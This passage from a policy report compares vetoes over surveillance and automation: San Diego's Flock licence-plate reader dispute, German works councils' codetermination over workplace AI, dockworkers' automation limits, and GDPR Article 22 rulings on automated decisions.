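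That same month, the police signed up for a free one-year trial of another Flock product, Nova, without telling the board. Nova combines plate data, video, emergency calls and police records, and the contract also offered data from other police forces. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the agreement public in April 2026. The police said that the ordinance exempts software for analysing data from technologies the council has already approved. They also said that they had never activated Nova and no longer planned to, and that it would not have used plate reader data. The board's chair, Tim Blood, told Axios, "If something is exempt it never gets to us". The board has no say in what counts as exempt, so a department that reads the exemption broadly can avoid review.

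On 30 April 2026 the board again voted unanimously against the readers, but this time it accepted the police's other 53 technologies. In June, four of the council's nine members tried to cut the $2 million-a-year contract from the budget but fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego.

Opponents of the readers gained a fifth vote, and with it a council majority, on 13 October. Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly supported the readers, turned against them because of residents' fear of immigration raids. McWhinney (2026), in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, reported the change that day. A week later the budget committee voted 4-0 to end the programme. The four included Kent Lee, who had voted for the readers in December. But Mayor Todd Gloria wanted to keep the readers and could veto the council's decision. Overriding a veto would take six votes.

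On 12 November news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Campillo withdrew his support, which brought the votes against the programme to six. The next day Gloria promised not to use the veto. The council voted 7-0 on 16 November, with two members absent, to end the programme. The scandal only partly explains the reversal, because a majority had existed for a month before it. The scandal made that majority large enough to defeat a veto and persuade the mayor not to try one.

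KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) and the KPBS coverage both report that the vote ended the city's agreement with Ubicquia and Flock, so San Diego lost its streetlight video cameras as well as its plate readers. By noon the next day, all police officers had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. The police keep footage already saved as evidence, and the rest is to be deleted. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its service. Ubicquia is to take down the cameras at no cost to the city. *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) gives the deadline as 1 February.

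### What the ordinances added

Santa Cruz and Mountain View faced the same choice in early 2026. Santa Cruz voted 6-1 on 13 January to end its Flock contract, after reports that outside agencies had searched its data on behalf of federal authorities including ICE. Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026) notes that the council left open the possibility of a replacement. Mountain View's police chief disclosed that unauthorized agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year, and the council voted unanimously the following month to end the contract, according to San José Spotlight.

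San Jose kept its cameras, but on 10 March its council unanimously approved tighter rules that the police chief had proposed, as KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026) reports. About 100 people spoke before the vote. Some opposed any use of the readers, and others worried that restrictions would make a useful tool less effective.

Oakland and San Diego have surveillance ordinances, but it is not clear that any of these three cities has one. Ozer's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* lists Davis, Berkeley and Santa Clara County as the places that had passed such laws before Oakland did in 2018. Mountain View and San Jose are in Santa Clara County, but the county's ordinance covers county agencies, not city police.

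If the three had no ordinance, then a city can refuse plate readers quickly through ordinary politics, because any council that pays for a contract can stop paying. Santa Cruz only had to give 30 days' notice, and Mountain View acted within about a month of its police chief's disclosure. San Diego, which had an ordinance and an advisory board, took just over a year to act after the board first called for it to stop.

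San Diego's ordinance made the council vote on the readers every year, separately from the budget. The annual review was due in December 2026, but the council's president moved it up to November when the misuse story broke. The ordinance also led to the board's list of faults, which opponents could cite. However, the council had approved the readers at the 2025 review. Between the two votes, members became more worried about immigration enforcement and lost trust in the police, and the ordinance gave them a convenient occasion to act on these concerns.

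### Whether the readers work

A city that refuses plate readers gives up a lot if they solve many crimes. San Diego's police told the council in December 2025 that the readers had helped in more than 600 investigations since 2024. They counted more than 420 arrests, 440 stolen vehicles and at least 20 guns recovered. They also said vehicle theft fell 20% between 2023 and 2024. By October 2026, Police Chief Scott Wahl was citing more than 900 cases.

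If 600 and 900 are counts of the same thing, the readers helped with about 300 cases in ten and a half months, or nearly 30 a month. At $2 million a year, that is roughly $6,000 a case, though the price also covers the video cameras. The police might have solved some of these cases without the readers, for example by finding a stolen car a day later through a parking ticket, but the figures don't show how many.

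The fall in vehicle theft is weak evidence that the readers reduced it. Campbell said in December 2025 that San Diego had had the technology for only a year and a half. If so, it operated for only part of 2024. Theft may also have fallen in cities without readers, so a useful test would compare San Diego with them.

The advisory board made similar complaints. Police reported that the readers had assisted with 11 homicide investigations, and the board asked how many homicides the city had in a year. It also asked for historical data on how often police closed cases, adding that even imperfect data might help. The board said weighing benefits against risks was the hardest part of its job, partly because there was so little data.

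There seems to be no independent evaluation of the readers in either city. In comments to the City of Oakland, a resident cited a study of neighbouring Piedmont in which over 99% of the readers' hits did not produce an investigative lead. Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence against the readers, because a false or useless alert may burden the police very little and one good lead could solve a murder.

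This gap in the evidence mattered less in San Diego because every council member acknowledged that the readers were effective, according to KPBS. Even Elo-Rivera, who voted against them, accepted that constantly watching everybody would be effective. The council later gave up the readers because its members thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Nobody yet knows how many more crimes will go unsolved as a result. San Diego could find out by comparing the share of vehicle thefts it solves before and after November 2026 with the share solved over the same period in nearby cities that kept their readers.

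### When a council ignores its advisers

Members of Berkeley's police oversight board resigned in January 2026, complaining that city leaders had "ignored" the board's advice on Flock cameras. The resignations left four people on the nine-seat board, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026).

Oakland's commission also changed, with four of the seven members listed in September 2025, including Hofer, gone by June 2026. On 4 June the five members present voted unanimously to send the police's annual report on plate readers to the council with a favourable recommendation. They found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. They also supported letting the police share plate data with two city departments for investigations of illegal dumping. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for the next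 month included a report on allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed Flock data illegally.

The departure of critics may have made the commission more compliant, but the commission also had an easier question to decide in June 2026. The police were then reporting on readers they already had and asking for a small change, whereas in October 2025 they had wanted to add hundreds of private cameras. Three of the five people who voted in June had been members the previous September.

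San Diego's board stayed and repeated its advice, and the council eventually did what the board had asked. The board deserves some credit for continuing to object, but its advice would probably not have prevented the scandal that secured the final vote. None of its four demands would have stopped San Diego's own police from searching for people they had no good reason to track. The demands concerned Flock's conduct, the security of its system, the division of IT work and residents' complaints.

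## German works councils and workplace software

A German works council has more power than the advisory boards in Oakland and San Diego, whose advice politicians could ignore. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a right of codetermination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". This means that the employer "can only act if the works council agrees", according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, which includes software among these devices.

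Employees have this power only if they have elected a council. They may elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but only 7% of workplaces have one, according to research by an employer-friendly institute cited by Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. Because these are mostly large workplaces, councils still represent about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

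### What counts as monitoring

German employees' representatives have had rights to information and consultation since 1920, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). The present Act dates from 1972, when employers were more likely to monitor staff with time clocks than with computers. In 1975 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled that the clause on monitoring devices covers any device objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The word "designed" in the clause could otherwise have limited it to equipment bought to watch people.

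Later rulings extended this considerably. In 2016 the court held that a company needed its council's agreement to let visitors post comments on its Facebook page, because the comments could concern the performance of individual employees. In 2018 it applied the clause to attendance records kept in an ordinary Excel spreadsheet and refused to make an exception for trivial cases.

On this reading, most workplace AI falls under the clause, because most of it runs under a user's name and stores what the user did. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, advises them to consider section 87 in every AI project. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it voluntarily through private accounts, so the employer could not see the data or use it to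 monitor them. If the company had bought the accounts, the council would have had a much better case.

The veto is also limited to monitoring and does not cover job losses. When AI leads to a major reorganization, the employer must inform the council and negotiate. According to Covington, the council can enforce a social plan, which compensates employees for their losses, but not an agreement on whether and how the reorganization happens. A telephone company could therefore replace half its call centre with a chatbot against the council's wishes, as long as it followed the procedure and paid the compensation, but it would need the council's agreement to start scoring the remaining agents' tone of voice.

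### What happens when the council refuses

Suppose the company plans to buy software that transcribes each call and rates how friendly the agent sounded. If the council says no, the company may not switch the software on. It can't treat silence as consent either, so a council that never answers also holds up the project.

If the company introduces software without the council's agreement, the council can ask a labour court for a preliminary injunction, which can stop the rollout or suspend a system that is already running. The court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A council elected after the software was introduced can claim the same rights over it.

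The refusal is not final, however. If negotiations fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which works as follows.

1. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints one.
2. The committee hears both sides and votes. The chair abstains from the first vote.
3. If that vote is tied, the members resume their discussion and vote again, this time with the chair.
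4. The decision replaces the missing agreement and binds both sides. The employer pays for the whole procedure.

If one side boycotts the committee, the chair and the remaining members can decide without it. Either side can appeal to the labour court within two weeks, but only by arguing that the committee exceeded its powers.

When the two sides vote as blocs, the chair decides. In the call centre, the chair might side with the company on transcription and with the council on the friendliness scores, or allow scores only as averages for a whole team. The Act requires the committee to consider the interests of both the business and the employees, which makes such a compromise more likely than a complete ban. Neither side can use industrial action to force an outcome, because the Act forbids it between an employer and its works council.

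The council can therefore veto the software until the committee decides, and afterwards only if the committee agrees with it. This limits the concessions the council can win by holding out, but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose each month of delay costs the company €50,000 and the committee would take four months. The company should be willing to concede up to €200,000 to avoid the committee, even if it is certain of winning there. The council's power here comes from the delay, so a faster committee would weaken the council without changing its formal rights.

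Legislation and collective agreements between unions and employers take precedence over the council's right. If either already settles how an employer may monitor its staff, the council cannot veto that monitoring.

### An expert at the employer's expense

A veto is of little use to people who can't tell what the software does. German works councils are better equipped to find out than the advisory boards in Seattle and San Diego. Employers must give them the documents they need and tell them about plans to use AI early enough for their objections to influence those plans.

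Councils can also bring in outside experts. They used to have to show that they needed one, and the employer could dispute that. Since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer must pay, and Covington warns that a dispute over this can go to court and delay the project.

In practice, the council still has to agree with the employer on who the expert is and what they charge, and the employer can dispute both. The expert also can't get information from a software vendor that the vendor hasn't given the employer.

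### Do councils keep technology out?

In a 2016 survey in Germany, 27% of workplaces without a works council had not considered digital technology at all, compared with 11% of those with one. This gap does not by itself show that councils encourage the use of technology, because councils are more common in large workplaces, which buy more technology whether or not they have a council.

In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018) tried to remove this effect. The survey covered about 15,300 workplaces and asked managers to rate, from 1 to 10, how well equipped their workplace was with digital technology compared with others in its sector. The main analysis used 3,529 private workplaces whose managers saw some use for such technology. After adjusting for size, sector, age, competition and workforce make-up, the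 researchers estimated ratings of 5.8 for workplaces with a council and 6.1 for those without.

That gap of about 0.3 points is small but fairly robust. It stayed at 0.3 when they gave more weight to the workplaces without a council that most resembled those with one. They found no reliable difference in how intensively managers had considered digital technology. This may mean that councils affect purchases more than plans, as a power to withhold agreement would.

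The pattern seemed to reverse where work was physically hard. In workplaces where nobody did heavy work, self-ratings were 5.9 with a council and 6.3 without. Where everybody did, they were 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. Genz and colleagues conclude that councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain. That may be so, but the evidence on equipment is thin. Only 46 workplaces had everyone doing heavy work, and the reversal was no longer statistically significant after the reweighting. The evidence was stronger for a reversal in how intensively managers had considered the technology.

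Monitoring software is closer to what section 87 covers, and the result there is the opposite. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a works council, a trade union or another official body representing employees, and 27% used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. After controlling for other differences, workplaces with a representative body were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor this way.

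In Belloc and colleagues' explanation, people work less willingly when they feel watched. A works council makes monitoring more expensive to introduce and restricts what managers can do with the data, but it can also make employees resent the software less, because somebody they elected has negotiated the limits. If resentment falls enough, an employer gains more from monitoring with a council than without one. Their mathematical model allows either result, so data are needed to determine which one occurs.

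Another explanation is that firms with representatives differ in some way the survey didn't capture. In many countries, employees gain the right to representation, or a stronger form of it, once a workplace reaches a certain size. The study therefore compared workplaces just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise be similar. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, representation was 4.6 percentage points more common above it than below it, and so was monitoring.

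The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the threshold affects monitoring only through representation, practically every workplace that gained a representative body because of the threshold must also have started monitoring. That is implausible when only 27% of all workplaces monitor. Chance may have inflated the second figure, or something else may change at the same thresholds. The difference in monitoring was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at workplaces closer to the threshold, and it was uncertain among single-site firms. The threshold comparison is therefore some evidence that representatives don't prevent monitoring, but only weak evidence that they cause it.

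### What happens to the workers

A veto could also change how an employer introduces a technology. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studies this using employment records of 17,721 German production workers in 718 plants. About half of the workers were in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The study pairs each of them with a similar worker in the same industry whose plant had never used robots. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The study then compares the two workers' careers after the robots arrived.

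In plants with a council, workers whose plant installed robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer than their counterparts. In plants without a council, workers exposed to robots saw no such gain, and after three years they were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere. By then, about 12% of all the workers had left their original plant.

Workers aged 55 and over gained most from works councils, which raised their chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points. Younger workers who left mostly found new work. Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their employees than other plants did, by about 5 percentage points before installing robots and about 15 points around the time of installation. These plants bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards.

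The protection disappeared where replacement workers were hard to find, and employers there kept their staff with or without a council. This makes the result more believable, since a council should matter most when the employer would otherwise dismiss people.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so their findings can all be true of the same workplace. It can own slightly less digital equipment than its rivals, monitor its staff more, and keep more of them when it introduces robots. A council would produce this combination if it bargained hard over all new technology and then accepted monitoring once the employer had agreed to limits.

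In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, an employer needs the works council's approval to monitor employees, while representatives in many other countries have only a right to information or consultation. Belloc and colleagues' headline figures combine vetoes with these much weaker powers, though they report similar results when they looked only at countries with special rights over monitoring. They cite Grund, Sliwka and Titz, who found that works councils made older forms of monitoring, such as formal appraisals, easier to introduce and that employees were more satisfied with their jobs.

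Findeisen and colleagues estimated who kept a job using plants that had already bought robots, so their estimates can't include workers at plants where negotiations dragged on until management gave up. They do report that councils did not hinder robot adoption, which fits badly with the lower equipment ratings in the 2016 survey. But robots are only one kind of digital technology, and the survey relied on a rough measure, managers' opinions about their competitors.

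None of the three studies isolates the effect of the veto. A German works council has a package of rights, including ones over working hours, dismissals, and health and safety, and a workplace without a council has none of them. The extra job security that Findeisen and colleagues found probably comes more from the rights over dismissals than from section 87. Employees also choose whether to elect a council, and they sometimes elect one because they have heard that management is planning something. Genz and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions for similar reasons.

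There seems to be no study of the veto itself. Such a study would follow individual software proposals and record how often councils refused, how long each dispute lasted, what the committee decided and what the employer finally installed.

### Agreements on AI

Most disputes never reach the committee because the employer and the works council sign a works agreement. The agreement must be in writing and binds the employer directly. Employees can waive their rights under it only with the council's consent. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but on matters such as monitoring, its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them, so an employer can't remove a limit on its software just by giving notice.

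AI makes such agreements harder to write. Section 87 covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction, so an employer whose vendor adds a feature every month could in theory face a negotiation every month. Many employers and councils respond with a framework agreement, which sets general rules in advance and leaves only the more sensitive uses for separate negotiation. In the call centre, a framework might permit any tool that drafts replies to customers, ban scoring individual agents, and require talks about anything in between.

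IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, has introduced AI for its own staff of about 2,500. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, employees first tried out AI together in a protected setting. Their experience became the basis for binding agreements, which are meant to encourage more use of AI and, in some cases, to rule it out.

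A veto before introduction normally makes people judge a tool they have never used. A limited trial first lets them find out what it does while they can still easily refuse it. IG Metall isn't a typical employer, because a union that defends codetermination has good reason to make it work in its own offices. A less willing management might use a trial to make the tool hard to remove.

Unions also want rules that apply beyond a single company. Klengel (2026) writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, a piece for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI, but that standards above company level will be indispensable in the medium term. This is plausible because a council negotiates with the company that bought the software and has no rights against the company that built it. In November 2026 the services union ver.di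 and a research institute published ten principles for AI at work, described in Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026). The principles are meant to reconcile innovation with employees' interests, but such principles aren't binding.

### The dispute over delay

Employers mostly complain about delays. In September 2026 their national federation, the BDA, called for a reform of the Works Constitution Act, arguing that codetermination dangerously slows necessary changes such as the introduction of new work equipment. Its president, Rainer Dulger, said that works councils are not "co-managers" and that the delays make companies lose orders and put off digitalization, which eventually leads to job losses.

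The BDA wants deadlines for negotiations and smaller councils. It also wants employers to be able to act provisionally in especially urgent cases, without waiting for the council or the conciliation committee. IG Metall rejected the plan the next day. The union replied in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall* that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger.

There is little evidence on how long the delays last. Covington says that conciliation often delays AI projects substantially. Lawyers who advise employers would know about such delays, but they also see troubled projects more often than smooth ones. The BDA's complaint, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports it, includes no figures. The lower equipment ratings in the 2016 survey are consistent with some delay, but a gap of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale doesn't suggest that councils widely block digitalization.

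One of the two main proposals is a fixed deadline for the conciliation committee, which the Act already requires to act without delay but gives no time limit. A deadline would shorten the wait and leave the decision with the committee. The other proposal, provisional use, would change the default by letting the software run while the two sides argued about it. San Francisco's Proposition E made a similar change for police surveillance. Much would depend on what counts as urgent, and the employer would be the first to decide that.

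The governing coalition also wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting codetermination, and it expects employers and unions to develop proposals. In December 2026 the BDA and the DGB, the main union federation, reached a joint position on the opportunities of AI for the economy but could not agree on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

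### Dockworkers on the American East Coast

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States have a veto over automation by contract, not by statute. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, negotiates one master contract with employers for ports from Maine to Texas. The contract bans fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, which still needs some human control, only after both sides agree on staffing and workforce protections.

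The dockworkers' veto covers what German works councils can't block, the replacement of people by machines. The dockworkers can also back their veto with a strike when their contract expires, which a works council may not organize. In June 2024 the union broke off talks over an automated gate that let trucks into a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, without union labour. A strike that October closed the ports for three days. The next contract, which members ratified in February 2025 and which runs until 2030, raised wages by about 62% over six years and kept the restrictions on automation.

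Terminals in Virginia and New Jersey have semi-automated stacking cranes, so the union does sometimes agree to some automation. Only West Coast terminals have gone further. A different union there accepted in 2008 that employers could automate, and a few terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless vehicles.

The veto is probably one reason for the difference, but how much it matters is hard to say. Most West Coast terminals haven't automated fully either, although their union can't stop them. Full automation is expensive, and whether automated terminals handle ships any faster is disputed. The East Coast employers may therefore have given up less than the ban suggests. Importers, exporters and their customers, who have no seat in the negotiations, pay for most of any lost efficiency.

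## The European right not to be subject to automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the closest thing in current law to a veto held by one person. In Germany, by contrast, the power to stop an employer's monitoring software belongs to the works council, not to individual employees. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously enough. Companies and public bodies must respect this right, but it has wide exceptions.

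### What the right covers

Article 22 applies only if no human plays a real part in the decision, and a clerk who approves every output doesn't play a real part. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

The decision must also have a legal effect, such as the loss of a benefit, or affect the person "similarly significantly". The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation has far too little effect on a person to qualify.

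Even then, an organization may leave the decision to software in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must let the affected person give her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

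Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. If no exception applies, the bank broke the law by letting the software decide. If the contract exception applies, the applicant could not have prevented the automated decision and can only ask a person to review it afterwards, so she has a right of appeal rather than a veto.

### A ban or a right to object

Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. If it is a ban, a bank needs an exception before it can let software decide about anyone. A right to object would let the bank use software to decide about everyone who doesn't object.

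Article 22 calls the protection a "right", and the law places it beside the right to object to other uses of personal data. *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021), by the legal scholar Luca Tosoni, relied on such points to argue that the protection applies only when people invoke it. But the exception for explicit consent would make little sense if automated decisions were already allowed whenever people stayed silent. The data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed. It called the provision "a prohibition in principle" and said that nobody has to invoke it individually.

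### Credit scores in Germany and Austria

The Court said this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which data it had used or how it had weighted them. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

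SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have been fully answerable, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank couldn't have explained the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

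The ruling didn't get OQ her loan. It sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court, which still had to examine whether a German law on scoring met the conditions for an exception. SCHUFA kept scoring people. It said that, according to its customers, the score was important but usually not the only factor in their decisions. If that is true, Article 22 does not cover most of its scores. To check, an outsider would need to see how each bank uses them. SCHUFA later announced a simpler score with 12 criteria that consumers can look up, though it is hard to say how much the ruling influenced this change.

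The same reasoning might have applied to Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare software, even though employees made the final decision, because the score determined which applications they investigated. But a court would also have had to find that an investigation affects an applicant about as seriously as a refused loan, which is far from certain.

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment, claiming that its method was a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It could not meet this duty by giving her a complicated formula, but it might do so by telling her how far different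 data about her would have changed the result.

The Court did not require companies to publish their trade secrets, but a company that claims secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. CK gained a stronger claim to an explanation several years after losing a €10 phone contract. The ruling also helps other people, because the rights to give one's point of view and contest a decision are of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

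### Uber and Ola drivers

An automated decision can end the income of a driver who works through an app. British and Portuguese drivers sued Uber, and British drivers sued its competitor Ola. They sued in Amsterdam, where the companies had their European bases. Some of the Uber drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for fraud. Uber replied that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

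The Amsterdam Court of Appeal mostly sided with the drivers in April 2023. In several of the dismissals, it found that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to do or how much they could influence the outcome. The court also applied Article 22 to software that assigned rides and set fares. It ordered Ola to explain its fraud scores and the earnings profiles it used in assigning work. Neither company could withhold everything as a trade secret.

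The drivers mainly won information, and even that came slowly. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions about two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Both companies could go on using their software.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for such workers. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it gives workers a right to an explanation and a review. The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so there is no evidence yet on whether platforms will hire reviewers who disagree with the software.

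### How often people use it

Nobody seems to count how often people invoke Article 22. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a Future of Privacy Forum report by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), collected more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and pieces of guidance from across Europe. That is a small number for four years in which banks, employers and governments made automated decisions about millions of people. But it leaves out requests that companies settled privately, and many people never learn that software decided their case.

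There also seem to be no general figures on how often a review under Article 22 changes the result. The closest evidence concerns reviews that the affected people had not requested. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz.

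The software may have been nearly always right, but a busy clerk also has little reason to overrule it. Reviews that people request should change more results, since those who ask tend to have grounds for complaint. Ben Green was more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable.

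### Britain changes the default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Organizations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, although they still need a lawful reason to use the data. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data.

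In return, an organization must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The change matters less to the loan applicant if her bank already relied on the contract exception, because she could already ask for a review and still can. It matters more where an organization had no exception and so had to employ people to decide. The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that the reform leaves individuals to notice and fight bad decisions. Both arguments have some merit, but the objection is strongest for people with little time or money, who are also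 more likely to depend on benefits and credit checks.

### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed its own change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its version of Article 22 drops the phrase "right not to be subject" and instead permits automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It also extends the contract exception to decisions that a human could have taken.

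The dispute over that extension is whether the decision or its automation must be necessary. A bank can't lend responsibly without deciding whether the applicant is likely to repay, but it rarely needs to automate that decision, since human loan officers made it for centuries. The contract exception therefore covers most lending if only the decision must be necessary. Requiring the automation to be necessary would limit the exception mostly to cases of overwhelming volume, such as an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job.

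Supporters of the proposal want legal certainty. Under the strict reading, a bank can't be sure that instant online loans are legal, even if most customers like them and anyone can ask for a review. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, called Article 22 one of the GDPR's "strongest safeguards" and warned that the new test would weaken it. EDRi also objected that the proposal abandons the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. This objection seems weaker, because the words "only where" still forbid everything outside the exceptions. Widening the contract exception would matter more, because it would let more companies automate decisions and review them afterwards.

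National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed to drop the changes to Article 22 in their first draft, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. By April 2026 they had restored the easier contract test. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the new draft, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and the language of rights. However, under recital 38 of that draft, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it.

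A recital is an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law. Recitals can influence how courts read a law but aren't binding like its articles, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out. Recital 38, which was still in the Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one. That would protect applicants from needlessly intrusive software but wouldn't give them a human decision-maker.

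The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but the German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. He expects the European Parliament's position in February. The final negotiations can start only after that, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled to the package's privacy rules. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

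Another part of the package could affect whether people can use Article 22 at all. The Uber drivers relied on the GDPR's right of access, which lets people ask an organization what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. The Commission wants to let organizations refuse access requests from people who "abuse" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might accuse a driver of such abuse if he wants evidence to challenge his dismissal. Under the Council's June draft, the organization would have to show an abusive intention, which is safer for the driver. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

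### One person's refusal and a group's veto

Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 applicants a year, a quarter of them wrongly. If 1% of those refused ask for a review, their cases are typical, and the reviewers catch every mistake, 50 people get their loans and the other 4,950 mistakes remain uncorrected. At €50 each, the reviews cost the lender €10,000, probably much less than fixing the software. A group with a veto could have made the lender fix the software before using it to score anyone.

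Unlike a group veto, an individual's refusal creates almost no hold-out problem. If one applicant refuses an automated decision, a lender can send her application to a loan officer and keep automating the rest, so she can't hold out for a share of its profits. Other applicants who prefer instant decisions can still get them.

But refusing may leave her worse off. A human decision may take longer, and a company may not offer one. Under the GDPR, consent isn't freely given if people can't refuse without detriment, but this doesn't help much when the company relies on a contract instead of consent. A driver who refused to let software assign his rides would probably get no rides. His refusal also wouldn't protect other drivers, because the software would still rank them and set their pay.

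A data protection authority can order an organization to stop an unlawful use of data altogether, so a ban can apply beyond the person who complains. This is closer to a collective veto, but the authority holds it. OQ could only ask Hesse's authority to act, and sue when it declined.

People affected by a system can also challenge it together in court. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud, after civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights rather than Article 22. They found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, so the system ended for everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

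## Aboriginal landowners' consent to mining in Australia's Northern Territory

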